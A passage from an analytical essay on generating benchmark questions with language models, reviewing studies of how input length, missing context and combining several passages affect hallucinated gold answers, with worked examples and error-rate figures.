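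Carbon, the stronger of the two Gemini models, answered 58% of the questions correctly, and Argon answered 48% correctly. But Carbon also gave wrong answers to about 5% of all the questions (11% of the remaining 42%), compared with about 2% for Argon. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Together with its guess rate, that implies roughly 65% correct and 17% incorrect, which is more correct answers than either Gemini model gave but also far more incorrect ones.

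These figures are mainly relevant to what a generator does when the passage lacks a fact. They don't measure how accurately a model copies a fact that the passage contains, and the 59% doesn't mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark items would be wrong. The test also encourages models to decline, whereas a generation prompt usually requires a finished item. A builder could change that by letting the generator skip a passage that doesn't support a good question. Argon looks more likely than GPT-6.2 Astra to use that option, though this extrapolates from a quite different task.

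## Whether shorter input makes a model invent less

Even a generator that may skip thin passages needs passages of some length, and the usual advice is to keep them short. The reasoning behind that advice has three premises:

1. A model invents less when its prompt contains the source text.
2. A model uses a short text more reliably than a long one.
3. What holds for models that answer questions about a text also holds for models that write the questions.

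If all of this is right, a generator that sees one short passage at a time should write fewer wrong gold answers. There is decent evidence that source text helps, and plenty of evidence that very long inputs can hurt. There is much less evidence that results from book-length inputs apply to paragraphs, or that results about answering questions apply to writing them.

### What source text does for a model's accuracy

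The written part of the Japanese bar exam gives candidates a long story, such as one about a payment dispute, and asks for a reasoned legal argument. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answer 21 of these questions. One version of the prompt contained older exam questions with sample answers. Another also included the text of the relevant statutes, which a legally trained team member had selected by hand. A law graduate then checked every statute and precedent the models mentioned and marked those that did not match the real law.

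| Model | False references without the statutes | False references with the statutes |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |

With the statutes in the prompt, o3 made fewer false references and Claude 3 Opus made far fewer, but GPT-4o made about as many as before. One person did all the marking, and several references often came from the same answer, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The prompt contained no precedents, and across all the answers 66.9% of the precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. Many of the remaining errors were therefore probably in references the model had no text to consult for.

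Web search had a similar effect on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, which hallucinated in around 60% of cases without it and about 30% with it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports these results from Halluhard, a set of 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. A model that searches has to find its own sources, so this test is harder than one that supplies the right page.

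These results support the first premise, but they don't justify using short input. The longer bar exam prompts led to fewer false references because the extra text contained what the models needed. A builder who cuts a manual into small pieces may remove that information. In the access-log example, the manual defined the standard retention period two pages away from the passage.

### Evidence at the length of a passage

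The most relevant experiment on length is in *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024), which used 300 true-or-false problems that each depend on two facts. For example, given that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, the model must judge whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. Each fact opens a separate short paragraph. The researchers surrounded the two paragraphs with irrelevant text to produce versions of about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens.

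Five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, averaged 92% accuracy on the unpadded problems, at 250 tokens, and 68% with padding to 3,000 tokens. Random guessing would give 50%. A benchmark builder might choose between these lengths, since 250 tokens is a paragraph or two and 3,000 is a long section.

Levy and colleagues also tried padding the input with copies of the same two paragraphs, so that the models had nothing irrelevant to ignore and could hardly miss the facts. They expected accuracy to hold, but it still fell as more copies were added, although GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lost less than they did with irrelevant text. When the padding was irrelevant, extracts from books lowered most models' accuracy more than paragraphs from similar problems did. The researchers had expected the opposite.

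The models date from 2023, and current ones would presumably solve these problems easily at 3,000 tokens. With longer input, the models answered "false" too often, gave no answer (which counted as wrong), or stated a conclusion before working through the steps. These errors were not really inventions. A generator that made such mistakes would write wrong gold answers, but mostly by misreading the passage.

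The filler also makes the result harder to apply to real documents. Levy and colleagues made sure that none of it was relevant to the question. In a manual or guideline, the rest of a section usually is relevant, because it defines terms, states exceptions and specifies which patients or products a rule covers.

### Length without search or distraction

A long input might cause errors because the model fails to find the relevant sentence, because irrelevant text distracts it, or because length itself does harm. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems, including school mathematics, MMLU questions and sums of a few numbers from a list, split each into the facts and the question, and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of filler between the two.

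To test whether the models could find the facts, Du and colleagues asked them to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did so without error for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems at 30,000 tokens, as often as it did with the short versions. Its accuracy on those problems still dropped by 24.2%. Across all the tasks, the researchers reported losses of 13.9% to 85%, even where the models could recite everything they needed.

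Next they replaced the filler, which was essay text, with blank spaces to reduce the distraction. Llama's accuracy on the sums still fell by 48%. They then masked the filler, so that the model could use only the facts and the question. This made the input the same as the short version, except that the two parts were further apart. Llama fell from 97% to 47% on the sums and from 63% to 42% on MMLU. Finally, they moved the blank spaces to the front, so that the facts came directly before the question. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for a small model from Mistral.

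One of their examples shows such a failure. The problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, the model correctly wrote that x2 is 100, but a few lines later concluded that it could not work out x3 because the value of x2 was missing.

Some models fall outside the range of 13.9% to 85%. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on these commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite from a long input, and they ran the masking test only on the two small open models. The experiment is convincing evidence that length alone can lower performance, but it is much weaker evidence about the large models that most builders would use to generate questions.

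Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant facts and then solves the problem from that copy alone. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised the Mistral model's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also added almost 6 points when there was no filler, so part of the gain came from the copying itself. A benchmark builder could similarly have the generator extract the relevant sentences from a long document and write the item from the extract.

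Irrelevant text can also make newer models less accurate by shortening the long chain of reasoning they often generate before they answer. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Shift* by putting a long stretch of Shakespeare in front of difficult science questions. The open model gpt-oss-120b generated about a third as much reasoning as it did without the Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.6% in both cases.

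Most of the missing reasoning was double-checking. In a test with the model Qwen3-32B, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly complete chains of reasoning and let the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the same problem and reasoning. If generators behave like this, a long document could make them less likely to notice a mistake in their own gold answer. However, the losses were mainly on medium and hard problems, and copying a fact from a document is usually easy.

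### A lower score does not always mean more invention

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) compares passage-length inputs with very long ones. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable, because it sells software that finds relevant pieces of text so that a model doesn't have to read everything. But the company published its code, and its results broadly agree with those of researchers who have no such interest.

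In its most realistic experiment, models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations with a chatbot. One version of the prompt contained the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average. The other had only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did significantly better with the short version.

The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. The reply was wrong, but the model did not invent a date. A generator that makes this kind of mistake would miss some usable facts, so the builder would lose a few questions, but the mistake would not add errors to the answer key.

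Other models did produce false answers. In another experiment, Chroma hid a sentence among unrelated research papers. The sentence gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, which was to write every week. Chroma then added near misses, such as a tip from a college professor to write every day. One near miss lowered the models' scores, four lowered them further, and the effect grew as the input got longer. GPT models had the highest rates of confident wrong answers, and Claude models the lowest.

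Long technical documents contain many similar details with different values, such as a threshold for two groups of patients or a setting in two versions of a program. A model with the whole document in its prompt could easily attach the right number to the wrong group. Splitting the document into short passages removes many of these similar details from the prompt, which seems a better reason to use short passages than the reduction in tokens.

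Chroma's comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from length. To make the 300-token prompts, Chroma started from human labels of the relevant parts and adjusted them by hand, so the model didn't have to search for those parts itself. A pipeline that splits documents at section headings can't guarantee that each piece contains everything relevant.

### Roig's trap questions

Most of these experiments count wrong answers of any kind. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced RIKER, a method that measures invention separately. RIKER reverses the usual order by creating the facts before the documents. Software fills a database with fictional facts, such as the parties, dates, rents and clauses of a set of leases, then inserts them into document templates with varied wording and structure. The database keeps the facts consistent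 across documents, so a person who manages a department in one file still manages it in the next.

The correct answers come straight from the database. For instance, a simple query gives the total rent that one landlord collects in a given month. No language model writes the documents, so none can introduce an error into the answer key. A benchmark builder could avoid hallucinated gold answers entirely this way, but only for a test about invented documents. It would not help the builders of chATLAS, who need questions about real ones.

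Because the database is complete, RIKER can also include trap questions, to which any specific answer is an invention. Some are about people or companies that appear in none of the documents, and others are about an optional detail that a particular document leaves out. Roig defines a model's fabrication rate as the share of trap questions it fails.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied the method to 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study used about 172 billion tokens. Roig tested all 35 models with inputs of 32,000 tokens, 26 also with 128,000 and 11 also with 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, and the study used three makes of hardware. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The hardware made almost no difference. The table gives some of the best-case fabrication rates,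 the lowest each model reached at any temperature and on any hardware.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |
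| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.67% | 53.89% | not tested |

Fabrication typically rose only modestly with longer input. Among the 26 models with results at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more with the longer input and 7 fabricated less, and the median change was a rise of about 4 points. Roig concludes that fabrication rises steeply with length, which is true of some models, such as GLM 4.6, which went from failing one trap in 14 to failing more than two in three. Fabricating less did not always mean performing better overall. Llama 3.1 8B failed fewer traps at 128,000 tokens, but its accuracy over all the questions fell by 10 points.

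The lowest rate of any model rose from 1.19% to 3.19% to 10.25% as the input grew. The last increase is hard to interpret because GLM 4.5, the best model at both shorter lengths, was not tested at 200,000 tokens. The rate for Qwen3 Next, the best model at that length, rose by only about 3 points over the whole range.

The choice of model mattered far more than the length of the input. At 32,000 tokens, best-case fabrication rates ranged from 1.19% to 78.27%, and the median model fabricated on about a quarter of the traps. Some models were good at finding facts but still fabricated often. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about nine in ten single-document questions correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air failed 3.37% of the traps and Llama 3.1 70B failed 49.5%. Switching from Llama 3.1 70B to GLM 4.5 Air would reduce fabrication more than cutting the input from 128,000 tokens to 32,000.

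Roig's shortest input, 32,000 tokens, is very long for a question-writing pipeline. It is more than 200 times as long as the 80-word passage about the French campaigns, which is a little over 100 tokens. The study therefore doesn't show whether a generator invents less with 300 tokens than with 3,000. The rate of invention may keep falling as inputs get shorter than 32,000 tokens, or it may already be flat there for good models.

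RIKER also lengthens its inputs by adding documents. Each new lease contains more names and amounts that resemble the ones in the question, so the number of similar details grows with the input length. Roig tested no commercial models.

### Studies in which longer input did little harm

Galileo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, published the index *A Ranking & Evaluation Framework For LLM Hallucinations* in 2024. It covers 22 models and divides inputs into short (under 5,000 tokens), medium (5,000 to 25,000) and long (40,000 to 100,000). The article *Models Ranked for Hallucinations* reports that most of the models did best on medium inputs. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.94 on short inputs, 1.0 on medium and 0.92 on long, where 1.0 means that the input supported every response. The article suggests that people should perhaps give models more context than they think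 necessary.

Galileo's *Methodology* undermines that suggestion, because the short tests used different tasks from the medium and long ones. Several of the short tests came from existing datasets that require arithmetic, financial calculations or combining facts from different documents. The medium and long tests asked for a single fact from a company's annual report. A model could well do better on the medium tests because looking up one number in a long report is easier than doing sums with the figures on one page.

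Comparing the medium and long tests is fairer because they share a task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0 on both, while Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped by 0.08. One question was about the share of employees that the chip maker NVIDIA lost in a year. Given a long input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 2.7%, while Mistral Large answered 5.3%. So in 2024 the best models, but not all models, could already find a single fact in 100,000 tokens almost without error.

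Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, found something similar with more recent models. They inserted made-up facts into a shortened version of Balzac's novels and varied the input from 10% to 100% of each model's maximum. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 99% of the facts at its full million tokens, slightly above its average over all lengths. GPT-5 mini found 89% at its maximum of 272,000 tokens, below its average of 96%.

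They scored fabrication separately, and it depended even less on length. GPT-5 mini avoided it in 74% of cases on average and 73% at full length, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 86% both on average and at full length. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest drop, from 83% to 78%. The averages include the full-length runs, which slightly understates the differences. Even the shortest inputs were more than 12,000 tokens.

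For GPT-5 mini, the wording of the prompt made a much bigger difference. Telling it not to make anything up raised its score for avoiding fabrication from 74% to 90%. But it also missed more facts that were in the input, finding only 72% of them at full length. Someone building a question generator could accept this more easily than someone who needs one particular answer, because a generator has plenty of facts to choose from.

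*When Context Overwhelms* (2026) compares three ways of supplying text to one open model, K2-Think-v2: whole documents, only the pieces a search step finds relevant, and a hybrid of the two. On questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the model hallucinated in 12.3% of cases with whole documents and in 10.3% with the search step. On questions about conversations based on several documents, the rate ranged from about 20% to 33%, with no consistent trend as the researchers added irrelevant documents.

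The most recent results come from Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, last updated in August 2026. It has 204 traps about transcripts of company earnings calls. In one, the model has to assess a claim that DocuSign reported carbon emissions of 8,700 tonnes for a certain quarter. The call never mentioned emissions, so the correct response is "not mentioned". Transcripts from other companies fill the rest of the input, and many discuss figures of the same kind.

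| Model | Input in tokens | Traps avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, used as an agent | 850,000 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000,000 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 850,000 | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 250,000 | 33.3% |

Claude Fable 5 received the 850,000 tokens as a file and used tools to search it, so it probably had only small parts of the file in its context at any moment. Its perfect score therefore doesn't show that length no longer matters. If anything, the result favours short input, provided that the model can choose what to read and go back for more.

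GPT-5.5's result is better evidence against the second premise. The model did have a million tokens in its context, and it failed only about four of the 204 traps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long input forces a model to invent. But HALC-Bench has no short version for comparison, and GPT-5.5 might have avoided all of the traps if it had been given one transcript at a time. The test also contains only traps, so a model could score 100% by answering "not mentioned" every time.

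None of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or the Gemini 4 models. These models guess at very different rates when they have no source text, which suggests that they would also differ in how they handle information missing from a long document.

### Why Vectara's leaderboards cannot isolate length

People often cite a leaderboard by Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, as evidence that longer documents cause more hallucination. Each model summarises a set of articles, and its hallucination rate is the share of summaries in which Vectara's own software detects unsupported statements. On the original leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%. At the launch of a new version in November 2025, the lowest rate was 3.3%, and models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%.

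The new articles are longer, at up to 32,000 tokens, but Vectara also made other changes. It replaced the original 1,000 articles with over 7,700 new ones, including difficult material from fields such as law, medicine and technology, and rewrote the prompt. Any of these changes could have raised the rates, and Vectara advises against comparing the two versions.

Vectara also sorted the new articles into ten groups by length and found that models generally hallucinated more on the longer ones. This is a better comparison because the prompt and the detector stay the same, but the longer articles may also be more technical. They probably also lead to longer summaries, because the prompt limits a summary to 20% of the original. Longer summaries would raise the hallucination rate per summary even if the rate per sentence stayed the same. If every sentence had a 1% chance of containing something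 unsupported, a summary of 5 sentences would have a 5% chance of including at least one such sentence, and a summary of 50 sentences would have a 39% chance. This effect would not apply to a question generator, which writes one question and one answer regardless of the passage's length.

### From answering questions to writing them

In nearly all of these studies, the model answered questions that someone else had written. None of them varied how much text a question generator was given and then had experts count the errors in its questions. The reviews of generated questions don't test this either. Majurski and Matuszek, for instance, had no second batch generated from longer or shorter text for comparison. The third premise therefore remains an assumption.

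It is reasonable to assume that shorter input reduces some errors. To write a gold answer, a generator has to read the passage, using the same abilities it uses to answer questions. If near misses in a long document lead it to confuse two groups of patients when it answers questions, they will probably also confuse it when it writes gold answers.

For other errors, the comparison does not hold. A model answering a question has to find a particular fact, wherever it is in the input, while a model generating questions can use any fact and will probably pick a prominent one. Much of the decline in performance in the long-input experiments came from having to find or combine particular pieces of information, so a generator might handle long documents better than those experiments suggest. Its questions might then all be about the same few prominent facts, which would limit coverage but would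 not be hallucination.

Trap questions are also less common in generation, because a generator is unlikely to ask about a company that its source never mentions. The closest equivalent is a prompt that requires more than the passage can supply, and this problem gets worse as the passage gets shorter. A long section can usually support five questions, but a short paragraph may support only two, so the generator has to make up the rest.

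The biggest difference between these experiments and a pipeline that cuts a document into pieces is that the experiments' short inputs contain everything the model needs. The shortest version of Levy and colleagues' problems includes both necessary facts, Chroma's 300-token prompts include all the relevant parts of the conversation, and Du and colleagues never remove any of the facts. The experiments compare a complete short text with the same text plus irrelevant material. A pipeline removes text whether or not it is relevant, and the bar exam study suggests what happens when a model lacks the text it needs. None of the experiments measured the harm from removing relevant text, so they can't show whether it outweighs the benefit of a shorter input.

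Some faults probably have little to do with input length. A longer extract would prevent the Fort Necessity error, for example, only if it happened to mention that the French took the fort.

A simple experiment could test this. The same generator would write the same number of items about the same facts from a paragraph, a section and a whole document. Experts with access to the full document would then review the items in random order, without knowing how much text the generator had been given for each one. Fixing the facts in advance would stop the generator from choosing easier ones when it had more text.

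The main obstacle is the number of items the researchers would have to read. If 4% of items from short passages and 8% of items from long ones were faulty, they would need about 1,100 items, 550 for each length, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A smaller difference would require many more.

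## Generating from one passage or from several

Context size also includes the number of separate passages. Combining two short paragraphs can be harder than reading one long section, because a section usually keeps to one subject and uses its terms consistently. Paragraphs from two documents may use the same name for different things or describe different groups of patients, and a reader who has only those paragraphs may not be able to tell.

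Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while keeping the total length fixed. (The first author is Shahar Levy, not the Mosh Levy who ran the padding experiments.) Each question needs facts from two to four Wikipedia paragraphs, and the full version adds related but unhelpful paragraphs to bring the total to 20. The researchers removed the unhelpful paragraphs in stages and filled the space with more of the text surrounding the remaining ones.

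Four of the six models did better with fewer documents, typically by 5% to 10%, while the two Qwen2 models did about equally well however many they were given. When the unhelpful paragraphs came from random articles instead of related ones, adding more of them helped the larger models. The drop in performance therefore seems to come more from passages that resemble each other, like Chroma's near misses, than from the number of passages. The models date from 2024, and they were answering questions rather than writing them.

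### What one passage leaves out

Generating a question from a single passage avoids confusion between documents, but the passage may not mention which disease, population, year or study it is about. *Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical case. A sentence in a biomedical paper gives the recall of a coronavirus test called N1, meaning the share of positive samples it detects, as 99.0%. The generated question asks for the recall of the N1 test, and the gold answer is 99.0%. The answer matches the paper, but the question doesn't specify the study, and another study with other samples could easily produce a different figure.

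Cutting text can cause this fault even when no model writes the questions. *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, deleted some parts of multi-part problems and then had to drop 79 of the 1,297 source problems because the deletions had removed a definition or other necessary context.

A passage may also lack an exception or a later correction. Suppose a foundation's handbook for grant recipients contains these four statements:

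| Place in the handbook | Text |
|---|---|
| Section 3, "Small grants" | Recipients must send the Halden Foundation a final report within 60 days of the end of the project. |
| Section 4, "Large grants" | Recipients must send a final report within 120 days. |
| Section 9, "Fieldwork" | Small-grant projects that include fieldwork have 90 days to report. |
| Appendix, "Changes for 2026" | In section 3, replace "60 days" with "45 days". |

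The generator receives the text of section 3 without its heading. It writes a question about how many days after a project ends a recipient has to send the Halden Foundation a final report, with 60 as the gold answer and 30, 45 and 90 as distractors. Anyone who checks the item against section 3 will approve it.

Under the full handbook, 60 days is wrong for every grant. Most small grants have 45 days, small grants with fieldwork have 90, and large grants have 120. Two of the distractors are therefore correct for some recipients, and a model that answered from the whole handbook would be marked wrong for choosing either.

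### What generators ask about a single paragraph

In *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each write four questions per paragraph for 256 Wikipedia paragraphs, or 1,024 per model. They added the article and section titles to each paragraph and told the models to make every question self-contained.

The study measured six traits of each question: its type, its length, how much of the paragraph it drew on, how well a model could answer it with the paragraph, how well a model could answer it without the paragraph, and how long the answer needed to be. GPT-4o did the ratings. Its scores for answers had a correlation of 0.77 with human scores, compared with 0.85 between human raters.

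The models used little of the text they were given. GPT-4o's questions drew on about 27% of the sentences in a paragraph, or roughly one and a half out of five or six. Only about 1% of either model's questions required reasoning across several facts, compared with 13% in HotpotQA, whose questions people wrote from several passages at a time. Benchmark builders who want questions that combine facts will have to ask the model for them.

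Descriptive questions were also more common in the models' output, at 44% for Llama and 29% for GPT-4o, compared with at most 3% in either human-written set. Such questions tend to have more than one good answer. For example, one question generated from a paragraph about the American gold dollar was why the coins that the Dahlonega mint produced in 1860 were significant. The answer generated with the paragraph was that the mint made only 1,566 of them and about a hundred survive. The answer generated without it was that they were among the last coins made there before the Civil War closed the mint. Both answers received a 5. If the first were the reference answer, a judge model could easily mark the second wrong.

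Models could answer most of the questions well when given the paragraph. But their answers were also rated against that paragraph, so the test could not detect an answer that the rest of the article contradicts. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to count false gold answers, and an error rate can't be calculated from their figures.

Sources sometimes disagree, and a generator given only one of them can't detect this. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of a set of short factual questions, leaves out questions whose sources gave irreconcilable answers. It also reports that some dates in the answer key were more precise than the question required, and others less precise.

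Asking for more specific questions should reduce hallucination. For this reason, the pipeline in *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (2025) first prompts for questions that are as specific as possible, then loosens the wording of any that sound too specific for a real user. The second step needs care because the details that make a question sound stilted, such as a date or the full name of a regulation, often limit it to one answer.

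### What can go wrong between passages

A *multi-hop* question needs facts from two or more passages. *HopWeaver* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that writes such questions from Wikipedia without human help. A model picks a *bridge*, such as a person or a place, from one article, and a search finds other articles that add something new about it. The model then writes two smaller questions. The bridge is the answer to the first and appears in the second. Finally, it merges the two into one question that describes the bridge without naming it.

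A question that combines two passages is valid only if the bridge, the entity that links them, is the same in both. Suppose one passage reports that Georgia introduced a flat income tax in 2005, and another that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia. A generator that confuses the two Georgias could ask for the capital of the place that introduced a flat income tax in 2005 and give "Atlanta" as the gold answer. Each passage is accurate, but the first is about the country, whose capital is Tbilisi. A generator given only one of the passages could not make this mistake.

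Describing the bridge instead of naming it adds another risk, because the description has to fit exactly one thing. One three-step question in *HopWeaver* is about a jazz quintet "led by the musician honored posthumously by Didier Lockwood in 2000". That musician is Stéphane Grappelli, but the articles only establish that he co-founded the quintet. Many jazz fans would call the other founder, Django Reinhardt, its leader.

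A supposedly multi-hop question may also need only one passage. In another *HopWeaver* example, the first article explains how a ligament forms where two parts of the diaphragm meet, and the second describes a syndrome caused by compression from this ligament. The question describes the ligament and asks for the syndrome. If an article about the syndrome also explains where the ligament is, as it naturally would, a reader could answer from that article alone. Shen and colleagues' rule against such shortcuts formally covers every document in the collection, but the model writing the question works from only two of them.

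A shortcut leaves the gold answer correct, but the question no longer tests whether a model can combine sources. People also write questions with shortcuts. Judge models accepted 90% to 99% of the pipeline's bridge questions as truly multi-hop, depending on the generator, and 93% of the comparable human-written questions in HotpotQA.

Connections between passages that the sources do not support are more damaging. *DocHop-QA* (Park, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) used software to pair biomedical papers that shared a keyword and had similar wording in their titles and abstracts. For most question types, a model then used the two abstracts to fill the blanks in a template. One template is for questions about the main challenges in X and how Y can address them. These questions presuppose that Y solves a problem with X, but papers with similar vocabulary may have no such connection.

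One of the resulting questions is about the challenges in understanding what the protein Sp3 does in tumours, and how a second protein, Foxi1, can address them by regulating a proton pump. Regulating a pump doesn't help anyone understand Sp3, so the question has a false premise even if both abstracts are accurate.

Park and colleagues also gave their judge models some scored examples. One is a question about how epigenetic mechanisms in lung cancer and health disparities among Arab Americans "differ in disease prevention". It gets low marks for its evidence, which covers only the cancer half, but 3 out of 4 for being realistic and fluent. Judges that follow this example will probably accept many questions that force two topics together.

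The pipeline of Lee and colleagues is designed to catch these joins before it writes the final question. A small model first writes simple items from single sections of 8,211 biomedical papers. Software then looks for sections of different papers that answer similar kinds of questions, and a model writes a question that connects an item from each. An early check rejected 693 of 14,365 candidate pairs, which left 13,672 multi-hop questions. About 70% of the rejected pairs had a weak or unnecessary connection. A rejection rate under 5% seems rather low for pairs that software had matched by similarity, though the matching may have been good.

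### How often multi-passage questions were faulty

Shen and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 100 *HopWeaver* questions by hand and judged 92 of the reasoning paths correct. Six had an information gap, meaning the reasoning was accurate but relied on something just outside the text that the pipeline had saved as evidence. One was ambiguous and one contained a factual error.

The six gaps are a version of the missing-context problem, since the pipeline kept too little of each article. Someone with the full articles could still confirm the answers, so the 8% is mostly not a rate of false answers. Only two of the 100 paths had a more serious fault. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for the 8% is about 3.5% to 15%), and the check covered questions from only one of the four generators.

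The pipeline had also discarded many attempts. In a separate run with another generator, it rejected 37 attempts while producing 100 bridge questions, 29 of them because the model could not write two valid smaller questions from the pair of articles. A pipeline that had to produce a question from every pair would presumably have kept some of those attempts.

For the science pipeline, Lee and colleagues kept a single-section item only if its evidence sentence appeared word for word in the paper. This check confirms that the sentence exists, but not that the answer follows from it, although they describe it as eliminating hallucinations. Four graduate students rated 210 of the items, and 202 got full marks. In most of the other eight, the question and the evidence did not match, so the researchers removed the 10% of items that matched worst.

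Joining items multiplies the chances of an error. If 202 of every 210 single items are sound and faults are independent, the share of pairs with at least one faulty item is

1 − (202/210)² ≈ 7.5%,

about twice the 3.8% for single items, before the join adds any errors of its own. The later filter should have lowered both figures.

Still, the finished questions did well in the most informative test, in which two biomedical experts answered 100 of them using the correct papers and scored 97.5%. GPT-5 graded their responses against the gold answers. The experts could not have scored so high if many gold answers had contradicted the papers.

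The experts' score doesn't measure whether a third paper supports another answer. Each question requires the tested model to identify one paper from a description, such as the one that measured pneumonia among Japanese participants in 2023. The pipeline chose the description that best separated the paper from 29 others, most of them related. When the researchers replaced those 29 with random papers, many of the "incorrect" choices turned out to contain valid alternative answers. A description that fits only one paper in its original set may also fit papers in another set, which would be a problem for anyone who reused the questions with a larger collection.

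The review of DocHop-QA was less favourable. Three experts, in computer science, biomedical engineering and medical science, tried to answer 50 of the questions and judged 84% answerable. They considered the other 8 unanswerable, a rate of 16% with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. Being answerable is also a weaker standard than having a correct gold answer.

The order of the steps may explain part of this. For most question types in DocHop-QA, the model wrote the question from the two abstracts, and software then searched the full papers for passages similar to the question. GPT-4.1 wrote the gold answer from those passages. In the simpler pipelines, the generator writes a question about text it has been given, so an answer usually exists. The DocHop-QA process did not guarantee that either paper contained an answer, although a filter dropped items whose passages were too dissimilar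 and the researchers checked items by hand.

These figures can't be used to rank the three pipelines, because sound reasoning, agreement with the key and answerability are different measures. They also don't show how much harm a second passage does, because none of the studies checked single-passage questions to the same standard.

### A generator that reads the whole article

If the main weakness of short passages is missing context, giving the generator the entire document might help. AstroMLab, a group of astronomers and AI researchers, did this in *AstroMLab 1* (Ting, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). They gave 885 review articles from the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics*, averaging about 15,000 words each, to Gemini 1.5 Pro one at a time. Gemini wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article, 4,425 in all, and cited the paragraphs that supported its answers.

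Ting and colleagues prompted Gemini to make each question specific to the article but general enough to stand alone. Experts read some of the questions and found the quality adequate, though the paper does not report how many they read. Ting and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may be too vague and that some answers from older articles may be out of date. *AstroMLab 2* (Pan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the group, describes the questions as designed to be independent of the results of specific articles.

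In *AstroMLab 4*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to clean the set of 4,425 questions. The model removed questions that depended on one paper's content, such as a particular numerical result or a choice of method, and reworded questions that referred to a paper unnecessarily. The cleaning removed 579 questions (13%) and left 3,846.

Gemini had the whole article each time, so a lack of source text can't explain why these questions depended on the article. A question can lack context either because the generator never received it or because the generator left it out. For example, a generator given only section 3 of the handbook lacks the information that the rule is for small grants, but even with the whole handbook it may leave the words "small grant" out of the question. More input can fix only the first problem. It might even make the second more common, because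 a long article gives the model more context that it could wrongly leave out.

Many of the removed questions may have had correct answers, so the 13% is not an error rate. The figure also depends on the judgment of one model, Claude. de Haan and colleagues report no human review of what it removed or kept, so it may have removed good questions and kept bad ones. AstroMLab did not generate a second set from single sections, so we don't know whether that would have produced more dependent questions or fewer.

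Giving the model the whole article doesn't prevent faulty reasoning either. One of Gemini's published examples is a question about why there are fewer bright quasars at redshifts above 5, that is, in the early universe. The gold answer is that there were fewer of the massive black hole seeds that quasars grow from, which may be defensible. But Gemini's explanation is that seeds became harder to form as the universe aged, which would make quasars rarer later, not earlier.

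### Options in between

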